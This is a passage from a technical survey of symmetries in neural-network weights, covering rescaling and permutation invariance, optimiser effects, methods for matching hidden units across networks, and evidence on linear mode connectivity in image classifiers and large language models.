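At x = (1, 1), the derivatives of the example unit's output are 2 for each incoming weight and for the bias, and 17 for the outgoing weight. The bracket is therefore proportional to 12 − 289 = −277, so the step reduces C from 121. For the copy with λ = 1/5, the bracket is proportional to 300 − 11.56, so the step raises C from −95. Both steps move the unit towards balance. This is typical of badly unbalanced units, because the larger weights have the smaller gradients, but the effect is usually slow because it is of order η².

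Adam breaks the conservation law even with tiny steps, because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size. Kim gives an example with two weights, a and b, and the loss (ab)²/2. The first Adam step subtracts the same number from both weights, so it preserves a − b instead of a² − b². With a step of 0.01, (1, 1) becomes (0.99, 0.99), whose product is 0.9801. The equivalent starting point (10, 0.1) becomes (9.99, 0.09), whose product is 0.8991.

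AdamW, the version of Adam usually used for transformers, also decouples weight decay, which means it shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the loss. It therefore does not minimise the penalised loss, so the argument that a minimum must be balanced no longer applies. The shrinking step leaves the ratio of the norms unchanged, and Adam's other step does not conserve C, so the two steps together are not guaranteed to restore balance.

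Kim proves that gradient descent, AdamW and Lion (an optimiser that uses only the signs of its averaged gradients) fail to keep two rescaled copies equivalent if both use the same learning rate. A matrix that is c times larger needs steps c times larger to stay equivalent, but its gradients are c times smaller. When gradients are smaller, standard methods take steps that are smaller or the same size. To keep the copies equivalent, AdamW would need a separate learning rate, weight decay and stabilising constant for each rescaled weight.

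Reordering units does not cause this problem, because Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate. Two networks that differ only in the order of their units will still differ only in that order after training, if their optimiser states start in the matching order and they train on the same data.

### How much the representative matters

To measure the effect, Kim trained a SwiGLU transformer with 123.8 million parameters for 10,000 steps, then reset the optimiser and trained four copies for another 5,000 steps. Before this second stage, he rescaled three of the copies by multiplying one matrix of each pair by a factor that grew with depth, from 1 to about 100, and dividing its partner by the same factor. The rescaling changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001. The table shows the final perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, averaged over seven runs.

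| Continuation | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original weights | 20.84 |
| Rescaled weights | 24.62 |
| Rescaled, then balanced at the restart and every 50 steps | 20.85 |
| Rescaled, then partly balanced on the same schedule | 20.85 |

The rescaling covered attention matrices as well as MLPs. In a separate test, Kim rescaled only the linear branch and the down-projection of SwiGLU layers. With 12 layers and factors up to about 27, perplexity rose from 31.79 to 33.37. With 48 layers and factors up to about 12,000, it rose from 28.48 to 63.24. Rebalancing with a small added penalty on imbalance brought it back to 28.46. These are single runs, but the larger effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

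Such factors are far more extreme than those ordinary training produces. Kim trained ReLU models normally for 30,000 steps. In the most unbalanced layer, the ratio between the norms of the two MLP matrices grew by only about 4% in a 24-layer model and 10% in a 48-layer one. Rebalancing a normally trained 24-layer model made almost no difference, with a perplexity of 22.91 against 22.88. Standard training therefore seems to keep the matrices close to their initial scales. However, these measurements compare whole matrices, and individual units could drift further apart without affecting them.

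Putting the weights in a canonical form when training restarts can stop the result from depending on which equivalent copy we use. If we balance both copies and transform the optimiser's running averages to match, the two runs start from identical numbers and remain identical. Kim confirmed this on GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, using attention matrices rescaled by a factor of 8. Without balancing, the rescaled run's most likely next token differed from the balanced run's at 7.3% of positions after 200 steps.

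Shirodkar changes the optimiser instead. For a pair of ReLU matrices, the method treats the logarithms of the two norms as separate coordinates. Rescaling shifts only the difference between these logarithms. The optimiser can handle that difference separately or freeze it while adapting to the sum and to the matrices' directions, so rescaled copies follow equivalent paths.

On small synthetic tasks, this reduced the drift of the difference to one-fourteenth of AdamW's, with the same final loss. A vision transformer trained with the method reached a validation loss of 1.71, against 2.12 with AdamW. A language model trained for many passes over 10 million tokens overfitted less, with a gap between validation and training loss of 0.67 instead of 5.88. The method also handles symmetries of attention, normalisation and the output layer, so these results don't isolate the effect of handling MLP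 rescaling.

### Models that ignore the choice

A program that takes weights as input does not need a canonical form if its design makes the choice irrelevant. For a SwiGLU layer, we could apply one function F to the invariants of each unit and add up the results:

F(g₁, d₁u₁ᵀ) + … + F(g_n, d_nu_nᵀ)

The sum does not depend on the order, scales or signs of the units. If F is continuous, the sum has no jumps near ties.

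Tran and colleagues build such symmetries into every layer of a network that takes the weights of ReLU, sine or tanh networks as input. Most of its layers are equivariant, so rescaling or reordering the input weights changes the layer's output in the corresponding way. An invariant layer then produces an output that these changes don't affect. Earlier designs that handled only reordering could produce different outputs for two rescaled copies of the same ReLU network.

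The larger symmetry group also reduces the number of parameters. Suppose a linear layer takes in the weights of a deep ReLU network and must return values that rescale in the same way. Between two hidden layers, rescaling multiplies the weight from unit k to unit j by λ_j/λ_k. No other weight has this factor, so the linear layer can only return a multiple of the old weight. In the design of Tran and colleagues, the number of parameters grows linearly with the number of layers and the sizes of the weights and biases, while in an earlier design that handles only reordering, it grows quadratically. However, these linear layers can't combine weights that rescale differently, so another part of the model has to combine them.

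Tran and colleagues tested their networks on predicting how well small image classifiers generalise, and on classifying and editing images stored as the weights of small networks. They report results competitive with designs that handle only reordering, which suggests that handling the extra symmetry reduces accuracy only slightly. A 2025 successor from Tran's group, *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, extends the approach to attention, whose symmetries, Kim notes, include more general matrices than rescalings.

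## How are the hidden units of two networks matched?

Two networks with the same architecture can learn similar hidden units in different orders. The units may also differ in scale or sign if the activation allows it. Matching the networks means finding the member of the symmetry group that brings one network's weights as close as possible to the other's. Sorting each network's units into a standard order is unstable when two units have nearly equal sort values, so matching methods compare the two sets of units directly.

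### One layer as an assignment problem

Take a GELU layer, whose group contains only reorderings. Join each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights into one long vector, called a_i for unit i of network A and b_j for unit j of network B. If a permutation π pairs unit i with unit π(i), that pair contributes

‖a_i − b_π(i)‖² = ‖a_i‖² + ‖b_π(i)‖² − 2 a_i·b_π(i)

to the squared distance between the networks. The squared lengths add up to the same total for every π. The closest match is therefore the one that maximises

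S_1π(1) + … + S_nπ(n), with S_ij = a_i·b_j

This is a linear assignment problem, where the goal is to choose one entry from each row and column of the score matrix S so that their sum is as large as possible. A layer of 512 units has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ orderings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in roughly n³ steps for n units. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) uses nearly the same score, without the biases, to align classifiers trained from different random seeds. To align more than two networks, it matches each network to the average of all of them, recomputes the average and repeats.

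Here is a score matrix for three units:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| A2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| A3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

A1 and A2 both score highest with B1. If we take the largest entry first, we pair A1 with B1, then A3 with B3, and A2 is left with B2, for a total of 17. The best total is 21, from pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, which lowers A1's score by one and raises A2's by five.

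The Hungarian algorithm also produces a proof that its answer is the best. It assigns a number to each row and column so that every score is at most the sum of its row's and column's numbers. No pairing's total score can then exceed the sum of all these numbers. In the example, 8, 7 and 5 for the rows and 1, 0 and 0 for the columns meet this condition and add up to 21.

The algorithm returns a pairing even for two unrelated networks, so a matching alone is not evidence that the units correspond. To judge whether they do, we have to look at the scores of the matched pairs.

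### Activations or weights

The score above compares weights. We can instead run both networks on the same inputs and compare their units' activations. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, reorder B's units to minimize the squared distance between the two networks' activations. This is again an assignment problem, where S_ij is the inner product of the two units' activations over all the inputs. Using correlations instead of inner products worked equally well. Singh and Jaggi (2019), in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, compare the values that enter the activation function, typically on 100 to 400 inputs. When they merged the matched networks, matching by activations and matching by weights gave similar results.

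Activation scores can match the wrong units when units that compute different functions have the same activations on the data. For example, if the inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, a unit that depends only on x₁ can have the same activations as a unit that depends only on x₂. Activation scores also don't include outgoing weights, so they can't distinguish two units that have similar activations but opposite effects on the output.

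Weight scores have the opposite weakness, because they treat every input direction as equally important. If the input x₃ is always zero in training, the weights on it receive no gradient. Without weight decay they keep their random initial values, but the score still counts them as much as any other weights.

Weight scores also require both networks to use the same input coordinates. This is automatic for MLPs that read pixels, but two transformers can represent the same information along different directions of the residual stream. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that when a symmetry relabels the coordinates of the residual stream, an MLP block's incoming and outgoing weights change but its hidden activations do not. We can therefore match hidden units by activation without first aligning the residual streams, but we must align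 them before matching by weight. Li and Shen do this by estimating a rotation between the two residual streams before they match the units of each block.

### Several layers at once

In a deep network, reordering one hidden layer also reorders the columns of the next weight matrix. Let A have weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, let B have V₁, V₂ and V₃, and let P₁ and P₂ reorder B's two hidden layers. Ignoring biases, the total score is

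⟨W₁, P₁V₁⟩ + ⟨W₂, P₂V₂P₁⁻¹⟩ + ⟨W₃, V₃P₂⁻¹⟩

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies corresponding entries and adds the products. The middle term contains both permutations, so the best choice for each layer depends on the choice for the other. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for three or more weight matrices, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

Their weight-matching algorithm therefore changes one layer at a time. With the other permutations fixed, choosing P_ℓ is an ordinary assignment problem with the score matrix

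W_ℓ P_{ℓ−1} V_ℓᵀ + W_{ℓ+1}ᵀ P_{ℓ+1} V_{ℓ+1}

The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights, both using the current matching of the neighbouring layers. The algorithm starts with every permutation equal to the identity, visits the hidden layers in random order and repeats until nothing changes. It must stop, because the total score never falls and there are finitely many permutations.

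However, it can stop at the wrong answer, even for two equivalent networks. Let A have one input, two hidden layers of two units and one output. Its first-layer weights are 1 and 2, its output weights are 1 and 2, and W₂ has 3s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. B is the same network with both hidden layers reversed, so its first-layer and output weights are 2 and 1, while its middle matrix equals W₂. The total scores are:

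- 4 + 18 + 4 = 26 with B as it stands
- 5 + 0 + 4 = 9 after reversing only the first hidden layer
- 4 + 0 + 5 = 9 after reversing only the second
- 5 + 18 + 5 = 28 after reversing both

Reversing both layers gives the correct matching, but reversing either one alone lowers the score, so the algorithm stays at its starting point. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) describes a similar failure in a linear network with three units per layer. Its method starts with a continuous alignment and gradually sharpens it into a permutation, which recovers the correct matching in that example.

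Singh and Jaggi make a single pass from the input to the output, using each layer's matching to align the incoming weights of the next. This would solve the two-layer example, but a mistake in an early layer carries over to all later ones. Activation matching avoids this interaction between layers, since a layer's activations do not depend on the order of units in other layers.

Ainsworth and colleagues found that weight matching took seconds to minutes and did about as well as activation matching. A third method, which uses the training loss to search for permutations, did slightly better but needed far more computation. In 2022 they were the first to show that two independently trained ResNets could, after matching, be joined by a straight line in weight space with no rise in loss along it. These were wide networks trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, matching reduced the rise in loss by 67%.

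### Scores that suit the activation

A raw inner product suits GELU, but for other activations it depends on weight scales that can change without changing the network's function. Suppose a ReLU unit in A has incoming weights (3, 4), and B contains a rescaled copy with weights (0.6, 0.8) and a different unit with weights (5, 0). The inner products are 5 and 15, so the wrong unit scores higher. The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so cosine similarity correctly matches the unit to its rescaled copy.

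*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) matches units by the direction of their incoming weights to follow them through a long sequence of sampled networks. If the units have biases, we can normalise w and b together. To include outgoing weights, we can balance each unit, as in the canonical form, and then take inner products. Multiplying the inner product of the incoming weights by that of the outgoing weights would also remove the scale, but it would not distinguish a unit from a copy with both sets of weights negated.

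Raw weights are the right choice for GELU, because the function determines the length of w and cosines would discard it. But Martinelli and colleagues found that a network with spare units may have learned −w where its counterpart has w, and a raw score would miss that pair.

A SwiGLU unit's function determines its gate row g and the matrix duᵀ, so these are what a score should compare. The squared distance between two units' invariants is

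‖g − g′‖² + ‖duᵀ − d′u′ᵀ‖²

where the second norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Expanding this as before leaves the score

S = g·g′ + (u·u′)(d·d′)

because the inner product of two rank-one matrices is the product of the inner products of their factors. If we multiply u by ρ and divide d by ρ, the factors cancel, whatever the size or sign of ρ.

The relative weighting of the two terms is a choice. Doubling every weight in both networks multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 16. Dividing each term by the norms of its vectors would remove this effect but would also ignore the length of g, which the function determines.

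For a bilinear unit, we compare the symmetrised tensors. The inner product of two units' tensors is

S = ½(u·u′)[(l·l′)(r·r′) + (l·r′)(r·l′)]

Row swaps and rescaling don't change this score or the tensor similarity of whole layers. Li and Shen apply the same principle to attention heads, whose internal symmetries include multiplication by any invertible matrix. They compare products of a head's weight matrices that these symmetries leave unchanged.

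### Identical layers that a permutation-only score mismatches

Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, match SwiGLU units with the raw score g·g′ + u·u′ + d·d′. This score allows for reordering but not for rescaling. To see how it can fail, take a layer with two units:

- unit 1 has g = (1, 0), u = (1, 0) and d = (1, 0)
- unit 2 has g = (0, 1), u = (2, 1) and d = (0, 1)

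The table compares this layer with three copies that compute the same function and keep the units in the same order. Each entry is the total score of a pairing.

| Copy | Raw score, correct pairing | Raw score, swapped | Invariant score, correct pairing | Invariant score, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Unit 1 rescaled by ρ = 10 | 18.1 | 22 | 8 | 0 |
| Both units rescaled by ρ = −1 | −6 | −4 | 8 | 0 |

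In the last two rows, the raw score is higher for the wrong pairing. In the second row, the enlarged u of unit 1 has a large inner product with the u of unit 2. In the third row, each unit looks like the opposite of its true partner.

This problem probably didn't affect Horoi and colleagues, because they aligned two fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model, which would have inherited nearly the same scales and signs. Alignment raised the average score on six reasoning benchmarks only from 63.3% to 64.4%. But in networks trained from separate random starts, about half of all true partners should have opposite signs, because initialisation normally makes (u, d) and (−u, −d) equally likely and standard training treats them alike.

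In an appendix on feed-forward layers, Sweeney treats the reorderings and sign flips of a gated layer as signed permutations, and shows that the hidden activations undergo the same signed permutation as the linear branch. When we match gated units by activation, we should therefore use the absolute value of the correlation, then check its sign to see whether the matched unit is flipped.

Sweeney sets aside the layer's other rescalings because they do not preserve lengths, but matching by weights has to account for them too. Replacing u·u′ + d·d′ in the raw score with its absolute value corrects the third row of the table but not the second.

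Once the units are in order, we still have to choose ρ for each pair to bring the weights themselves together. Minimising ‖u − ρu′‖² + ‖d − d′/ρ‖², where u′ and d′ belong to B, leads to the equation

ρ⁴‖u′‖² − ρ³(u·u′) + ρ(d·d′) − ‖d′‖² = 0

Horoi and colleagues derive an equation of this form for attention matrices and solve it numerically. For an exact copy with u′ = 10u and d′ = d/10, ρ = 1/10 solves the equation and reduces the distance to zero.

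### Units without a single partner

One network may compute 6σ(z) with a single unit while another uses two, 2σ(z) and 4σ(z). The networks may also have different widths. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, therefore let a unit divide its match among several partners. With n units in one network and m in the other, each unit of the first sends a total weight of 1/n, and each unit of the second receives a total of 1/m. The method solves an optimal transport problem to find the amounts T_ij, sent from unit i to unit j, that minimise the sum of T_ij times the squared distance between the two units' activations. For example, if the first network has two units and the second has three, A1 could send ⅓ to B1 and ⅙ to B2, while A2 sends ⅙ to B2 and ⅓ to B3.

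If the widths are equal, soft matching gives the same answer as the Hungarian algorithm. The cost is linear in the T_ij, so some corner of the set of allowed plans has the lowest cost, and by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem every corner is a permutation matrix divided by n. Soft matching therefore can't show that one unit has split in two unless the widths differ.

Sinkhorn's method produces soft matches even at equal width. *Bi-level Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Partial Domain Adaptation* (2025) explains that the method adds an entropy term, which favours spreading each match over several partners. We replace each score S_ij with e^(S_ij/τ), then alternately rescale the rows and the columns until they all sum to 1. A higher temperature τ spreads the matches more. For the unchanged layer in the table above, whose raw totals are 10 and 4, 73% of each unit's match goes to its true partner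 at τ = 3 and 95% at τ = 1. As τ approaches zero, the result approaches a permutation.

The soft result varies smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can adjust it. *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation* (2022) puts such a matrix in every layer and trains the matching to minimise any differentiable objective. But a matrix that mixes units is not an intertwiner of any of the usual nonlinear activations. Applying a soft match to a network's weights therefore generally changes the network's function, and only the final, sharpened permutation is a symmetry.

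Soft matching still has to match every unit. In *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) instead match only a chosen fraction of the total. They compared a simulated network of 100 units with two candidates. The first candidate had counterparts of all 100 units plus 60 units of pure noise, and the second had counterparts of only 80 among its 100 units. Full soft matching gave the first candidate a lower correlation score than the second (0.34 against 0.42) because it had to match the noise units too. Partial matching scored the first candidate higher (0.72 against 0.65).

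They also compared two ResNet-18 classifiers trained on ImageNet from different random starts. The synthetic images that most activated each unit in a pair were nearly identical for pairs among the best-matched 10%, but looked quite different for pairs among the worst-matched 10%. Choosing what fraction of units to match requires judgement. Kapoor and colleagues look for a bend in the curve of matching cost against the fraction left out, but warn that this rule fails when the curve has no clear bend.

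## Do independently trained networks differ only by these symmetries?

Two networks trained from different random seeds almost never give identical outputs, so no function-preserving change can turn one exactly into the other, though it may bring them close. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that, for wide enough networks, most of the apparent distance between two training runs comes from the order of the hidden units. After a suitable reordering, a straight line in weight space should join almost any two such trained networks without a rise in loss.

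The loss barrier makes this precise. If L(θ) is the loss at weights θ, the barrier between θ₁ and θ₂ is the largest value, over all α from 0 to 1, of

L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

Two networks are linearly mode connected if their barrier is close to zero.

Even two equivalent networks can have a high barrier between them. Take y = 3 max(0, 2x + 1) − 5 max(0, −x + 4) and the copy with its two units swapped. Both output −17 at x = 0. Halfway between them, each unit has incoming weight 0.5, bias 2.5 and outgoing weight −1, so the output at x = 0 is −5. Averaging a SwiGLU unit with its sign-flipped copy does more damage, because the linear row and the output column both become zero and the unit contributes nothing.

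### Evidence from image classifiers

Entezari and colleagues found that, without any reordering, barriers rose with depth. In networks with few layers, barriers first rose and then fell as width increased. On CIFAR-10, the barrier in training error was 0.49 for a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. For ResNet-18 it was 0.90, about the error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

Searching all orderings was impossible, so they compared these barriers with those between randomly reordered copies of a single trained network. Across more than 3,000 networks, the two kinds of barrier were similar. The conjecture predicts this, but it is weak evidence for deep networks, where both barriers are near their maximum and would be similar even if the conjecture were false. They also proved the conjecture for a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, but only at random initialisation.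 They left out ReLU rescaling because training tends to balance each unit's weights.

Better matching methods later gave more direct support. However, *BUMP* (2026) notes that the zero-barrier results of Ainsworth and colleagues were limited to networks with layer normalisation and 16 to 32 times the usual width. Ainsworth and colleagues could not connect thin networks, and concluded that permutations are necessary but not a full explanation.

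Part of the remaining barrier arises because averaging reduces the variance of pre-activations. Suppose two matched units have pre-activations with variance 1 and correlation 0.4. Their average has variance (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. *REPAIR* (Jordan et al., 2022) found that this loss builds up until units deep in the averaged network are nearly constant. Rescaling the pre-activations to restore their variance reduced the barrier by 74% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and by 90% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A barrier that remains after matching can therefore overstate how different two networks are, although identical matched units would lose no variance.

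Connecting networks in pairs is also easier than connecting many at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that existing evidence supports only the pairwise claim, in which a network's reordering may depend on its partner. The stronger claim is that each network has one reordering that connects it to all the others. The paper's preliminary evidence for this is that barriers among three networks fell as width increased.

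### Stitching two networks together

Godfrey and colleagues compared hidden layers by joining parts of two trained networks rather than averaging their weights. They ran each image through the first layers of one network, applied a linear map to the activations and passed the result to the later layers of the other. They froze both networks and trained only the linear map, called the stitching layer. If the networks differed only by ReLU intertwiners, a stitching layer that could only reorder the activations and rescale them by positive factors would lose no accuracy.

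The experiment used 32 pairs of five-layer convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds to about 91.3% accuracy. When the stitching layer could be any linear map, the stitched networks were nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder channels and rescale them by positive factors, they lost less than about 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one layer. The drop in accuracy increased through the third activation layer, then decreased at the last.

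For n channels, rank-one linear maps have 2n − 1 continuous dimensions and rescalings have n, yet the rank-one maps lost considerably more accuracy. The small loss with rescalings is therefore not just a result of having many parameters to fit.

Stitching worked less well inside the residual blocks of a ResNet-20, even with a full linear map, probably because the skip connection carries the first network's activations around the stitching layer and into the second network. In a vision transformer, reordering and rescaling also did badly at the end of each block. Godfrey and colleagues expected this, because no activation function acts there to single out the axes.

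### Similarity up to reordering and up to rotation

Godfrey and colleagues also scored the similarity of hidden layers directly. For each unit, they recorded its activations on many inputs and scaled this list of numbers to length 1, which removes the effect of positive rescaling. They then found the reordering that brings the two networks' lists closest together. If δ is the square root of the total squared distance and n is the number of units, the score is

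1 − δ/(2√n)

The score is 1 when the layers differ only by reordering and rescaling. They compared it with a similar score that allows any rotation or reflection of the layer. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the scores were:

| Layer | Reordering and rescaling | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

Rotations include every reordering, so they are expected to score higher. A score of 0.62 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.71 between matched units, and 0.44 to a cosine of only about 0.38. Units whose activation lists were at right angles would score 0.29. Many units in the later layer therefore had no close counterpart in the other network.

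A second measure adapts centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether the same pairs of inputs have similar activations in two networks. Standard CKA compares two inputs by the dot product of their activation vectors, which rotations preserve. The ReLU version instead uses the largest single product of corresponding coordinates, which is preserved by reordering the coordinates but not by most rotations. Under both versions, layers at the same depth were the most similar. The ReLU version is less well founded because the theory of CKA assumes a positive semi-definite kernel, and the largest product is not one.

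### Small transformers

Two transformers may use different directions of the residual stream for the same information. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) therefore aligned the residual stream by a rotation, the attention heads by a matching, and the hidden units of each MLP by a permutation.

They started from weight matching, then used gradient descent to adjust these transformations to lower the loss of models near the midpoint of the line. This learned matching doesn't change what either original model computes. They tested it on six-layer vision transformers and on a pair of six-layer GPT-2-style language models, all trained from scratch. The table gives the barriers on test data.

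| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

For the language models, a barrier of 0.41 still means that perplexity at the worst point is about 1.5 times the value interpolated between the two ends.

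The last two rows differ only in the residual stream, so the rotation accounts for the gap between them. Learned matching barely changed the permutations of MLP units and heads that weight matching had found, but those permutations may still matter. When Theus and colleagues started learned matching without weight matching, the vision models still had a barrier after 15 epochs. With weight matching, they had none after one or two. But the test also removed the initial rotation and head matching, so it does not isolate the effect of matching MLP units.

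### Models with billions of parameters

Li and Shen extended learned matching to public models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added the invertible matrices that can act inside each attention head, and they transformed both models instead of one. Each Pythia pair consists of one model trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and one trained on a deduplicated version of it.

| Model pair | MLP activation | Barrier before | Barrier after |
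|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | GELU | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | GELU | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | GELU | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | GELU | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | GELU | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-type, 1.8B | SwiGLU | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | SwiGLU | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Weight matching alone lowered the barrier for Pythia-160M only to 6.04 and raised the one for Pythia-410M to 5.65. Most of the improvement came from learning the continuous transformations of the residual stream and attention. Without the attention transformations, the final barrier rose from 0.18 to 0.37 for Pythia-160M and from 0.82 to 1.48 for ViT-Base. When Li and Shen let the MLP permutations change during learning, every unit kept its original match and the barrier stayed the same. They did not test leaving out the MLP permutations entirely, so it is unknown how much the permutations contribute.

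It is also unknown how much SwiGLU's rescaling contributes. Li and Shen define this symmetry but do not list it among the transformations their algorithm learns, and neither model in their ablations has gated layers. The two SwiGLU pairs ended with higher barriers than every Pythia model above. Unmatched signs could be one cause, since averaging a unit with its sign-flipped copy sets its output to zero. Gradient descent on the scale factor ρ could not easily correct a wrong sign, because ρ would have to pass through zero. But the LLaMA-type models were also trained on different datasets, so the table can't separate these causes.

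The low barriers also make the merged models look somewhat better than they are. Li and Shen learned the transformations on WikiText's training text and measured the barriers on its test text. For Pythia-6.9B, the model a tenth of the way along the line had a perplexity of 9.72, better than either original (13.22 and 12.98). The models along the line had probably adapted to WikiText, which the originals could not do. Perplexity at the midpoint was 15.71, 20% higher than the originals' average but 62% higher than that of the best model on the line.

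On other tasks, the merged models' performance dropped much more. Pythia-1B answered 83.9% of questions correctly on SciQ, a science test. The merged model scored 64.4%, and a model made by plain averaging scored 35.5%.

### Models that share a checkpoint

Entezari and colleagues note that networks that share the early part of their training are often linearly connected without any alignment. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists shared early training as one of the two settings where linear connectivity usually appears; the other is alignment by symmetries. Low barriers between models fine-tuned from one checkpoint are therefore little evidence that separate training runs find the same units, because the fine-tuned models inherited their units from the checkpoint.

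Horoi and colleagues' work on aligning SwiGLU layers is a case of this kind. Their three 8-billion-parameter models all descend from the Llama 3.1 base model. Horoi and colleagues subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-Instruct from those of Nemotron-Nano, a reasoning model built on it, and added the difference to Tulu3, which had been fine-tuned separately. Even without alignment, this raised Tulu3's average on six reasoning benchmarks from 29.3% to 63.3%.

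First aligning Tulu3's weights to Llama-3.1-Instruct's added only the 1.1 points mentioned earlier, and the MLP layers contributed nothing to that gain. The best permutation was the identity in every case, probably because fine-tuning had not moved the weights far enough for a different ordering of the units to match better. When the alignment was based on activations, rotating the attention matrices alone gave 64.5% and rescaling them alone gave 63.6%. Some of the individual benchmarks have standard errors of one or two points, so even the gain from rotation is uncertain.

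### Why separately trained networks still differ

An imperfect search explains some of the remaining gap. Li and Shen transform both models, although transforming only one can achieve the same alignment. Yet transforming both lowered the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18 for Pythia-160M and from 1.05 to 0.82 for ViT-Base, so the one-sided search had missed better alignments. Godfrey and colleagues' stitching losses may also be too high, since they trained a soft mixture of units and then rounded it to a permutation. Stitching a network to a reordered copy of itself would show how much accuracy this procedure loses.

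Networks may also spread the same features over their units differently, as in the earlier example with units for a + b and a + 2b instead of a and b. A linear map then converts one layer into the other, but no reordering does. The stitching results fit this explanation, because a full linear map recovered nearly all the accuracy that reordering and rescaling lost. Ainsworth and colleagues also suspect that linear relationships other than permutations connect the activations of separately trained networks. The evidence is not conclusive, because a full linear map is also easier to train than a permutation and may construct useful features from a layer that represents the input differently.

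Some independently trained networks compute different functions. The two ViT-Large models have ImageNet accuracies of 85.8% and 83.0%, so they must disagree on some images, and no symmetry can remove that disagreement.

Networks can also agree on realistic inputs without being related by an exact symmetry. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies layers in which fixed or missing weights make the units no longer interchangeable. A unit that cannot read a certain pixel may still recover its value from neighbouring pixels, so on real images it can compute the same feature as a unit that reads the pixel directly. This may require larger weights, and training tends to favour small ones. If the difference in weight size is large enough, separate runs can assign the feature to the same unit. If the units need weights of similar size, the assignment can vary between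 runs even though the architecture has no exact reordering symmetry.

### A low barrier without matching units

A low barrier does not show that units correspond one to one. Suppose two ReLU classifiers have 2n hidden units and no output biases. Network A uses only units 1 to n, network B uses only units n + 1 to 2n, and all weights of the unused units are zero. At the point α on the line between them, the incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights of A's units are all multiplied by α, and those of B's units by 1 − α. The resulting network computes

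α²f_A(x) + (1 − α)²f_B(x)

If both networks give the correct class the highest score, so does this sum. Every network on the line therefore correctly classifies all the inputs that both A and B do, even though no active unit in A is paired with an active unit in B. Real networks don't fit this pattern exactly, but wide ones have more room for such arrangements, and the earliest zero-barrier results for ResNets came from very wide networks.

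Matching can also lower a barrier without pairing every unit well. As Theus and colleagues summarise it, *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) found that weight matching works by aligning the weight matrices' dominant singular directions, along which they act most strongly. Units that matter mainly in weaker directions could remain badly matched with little effect on the loss.
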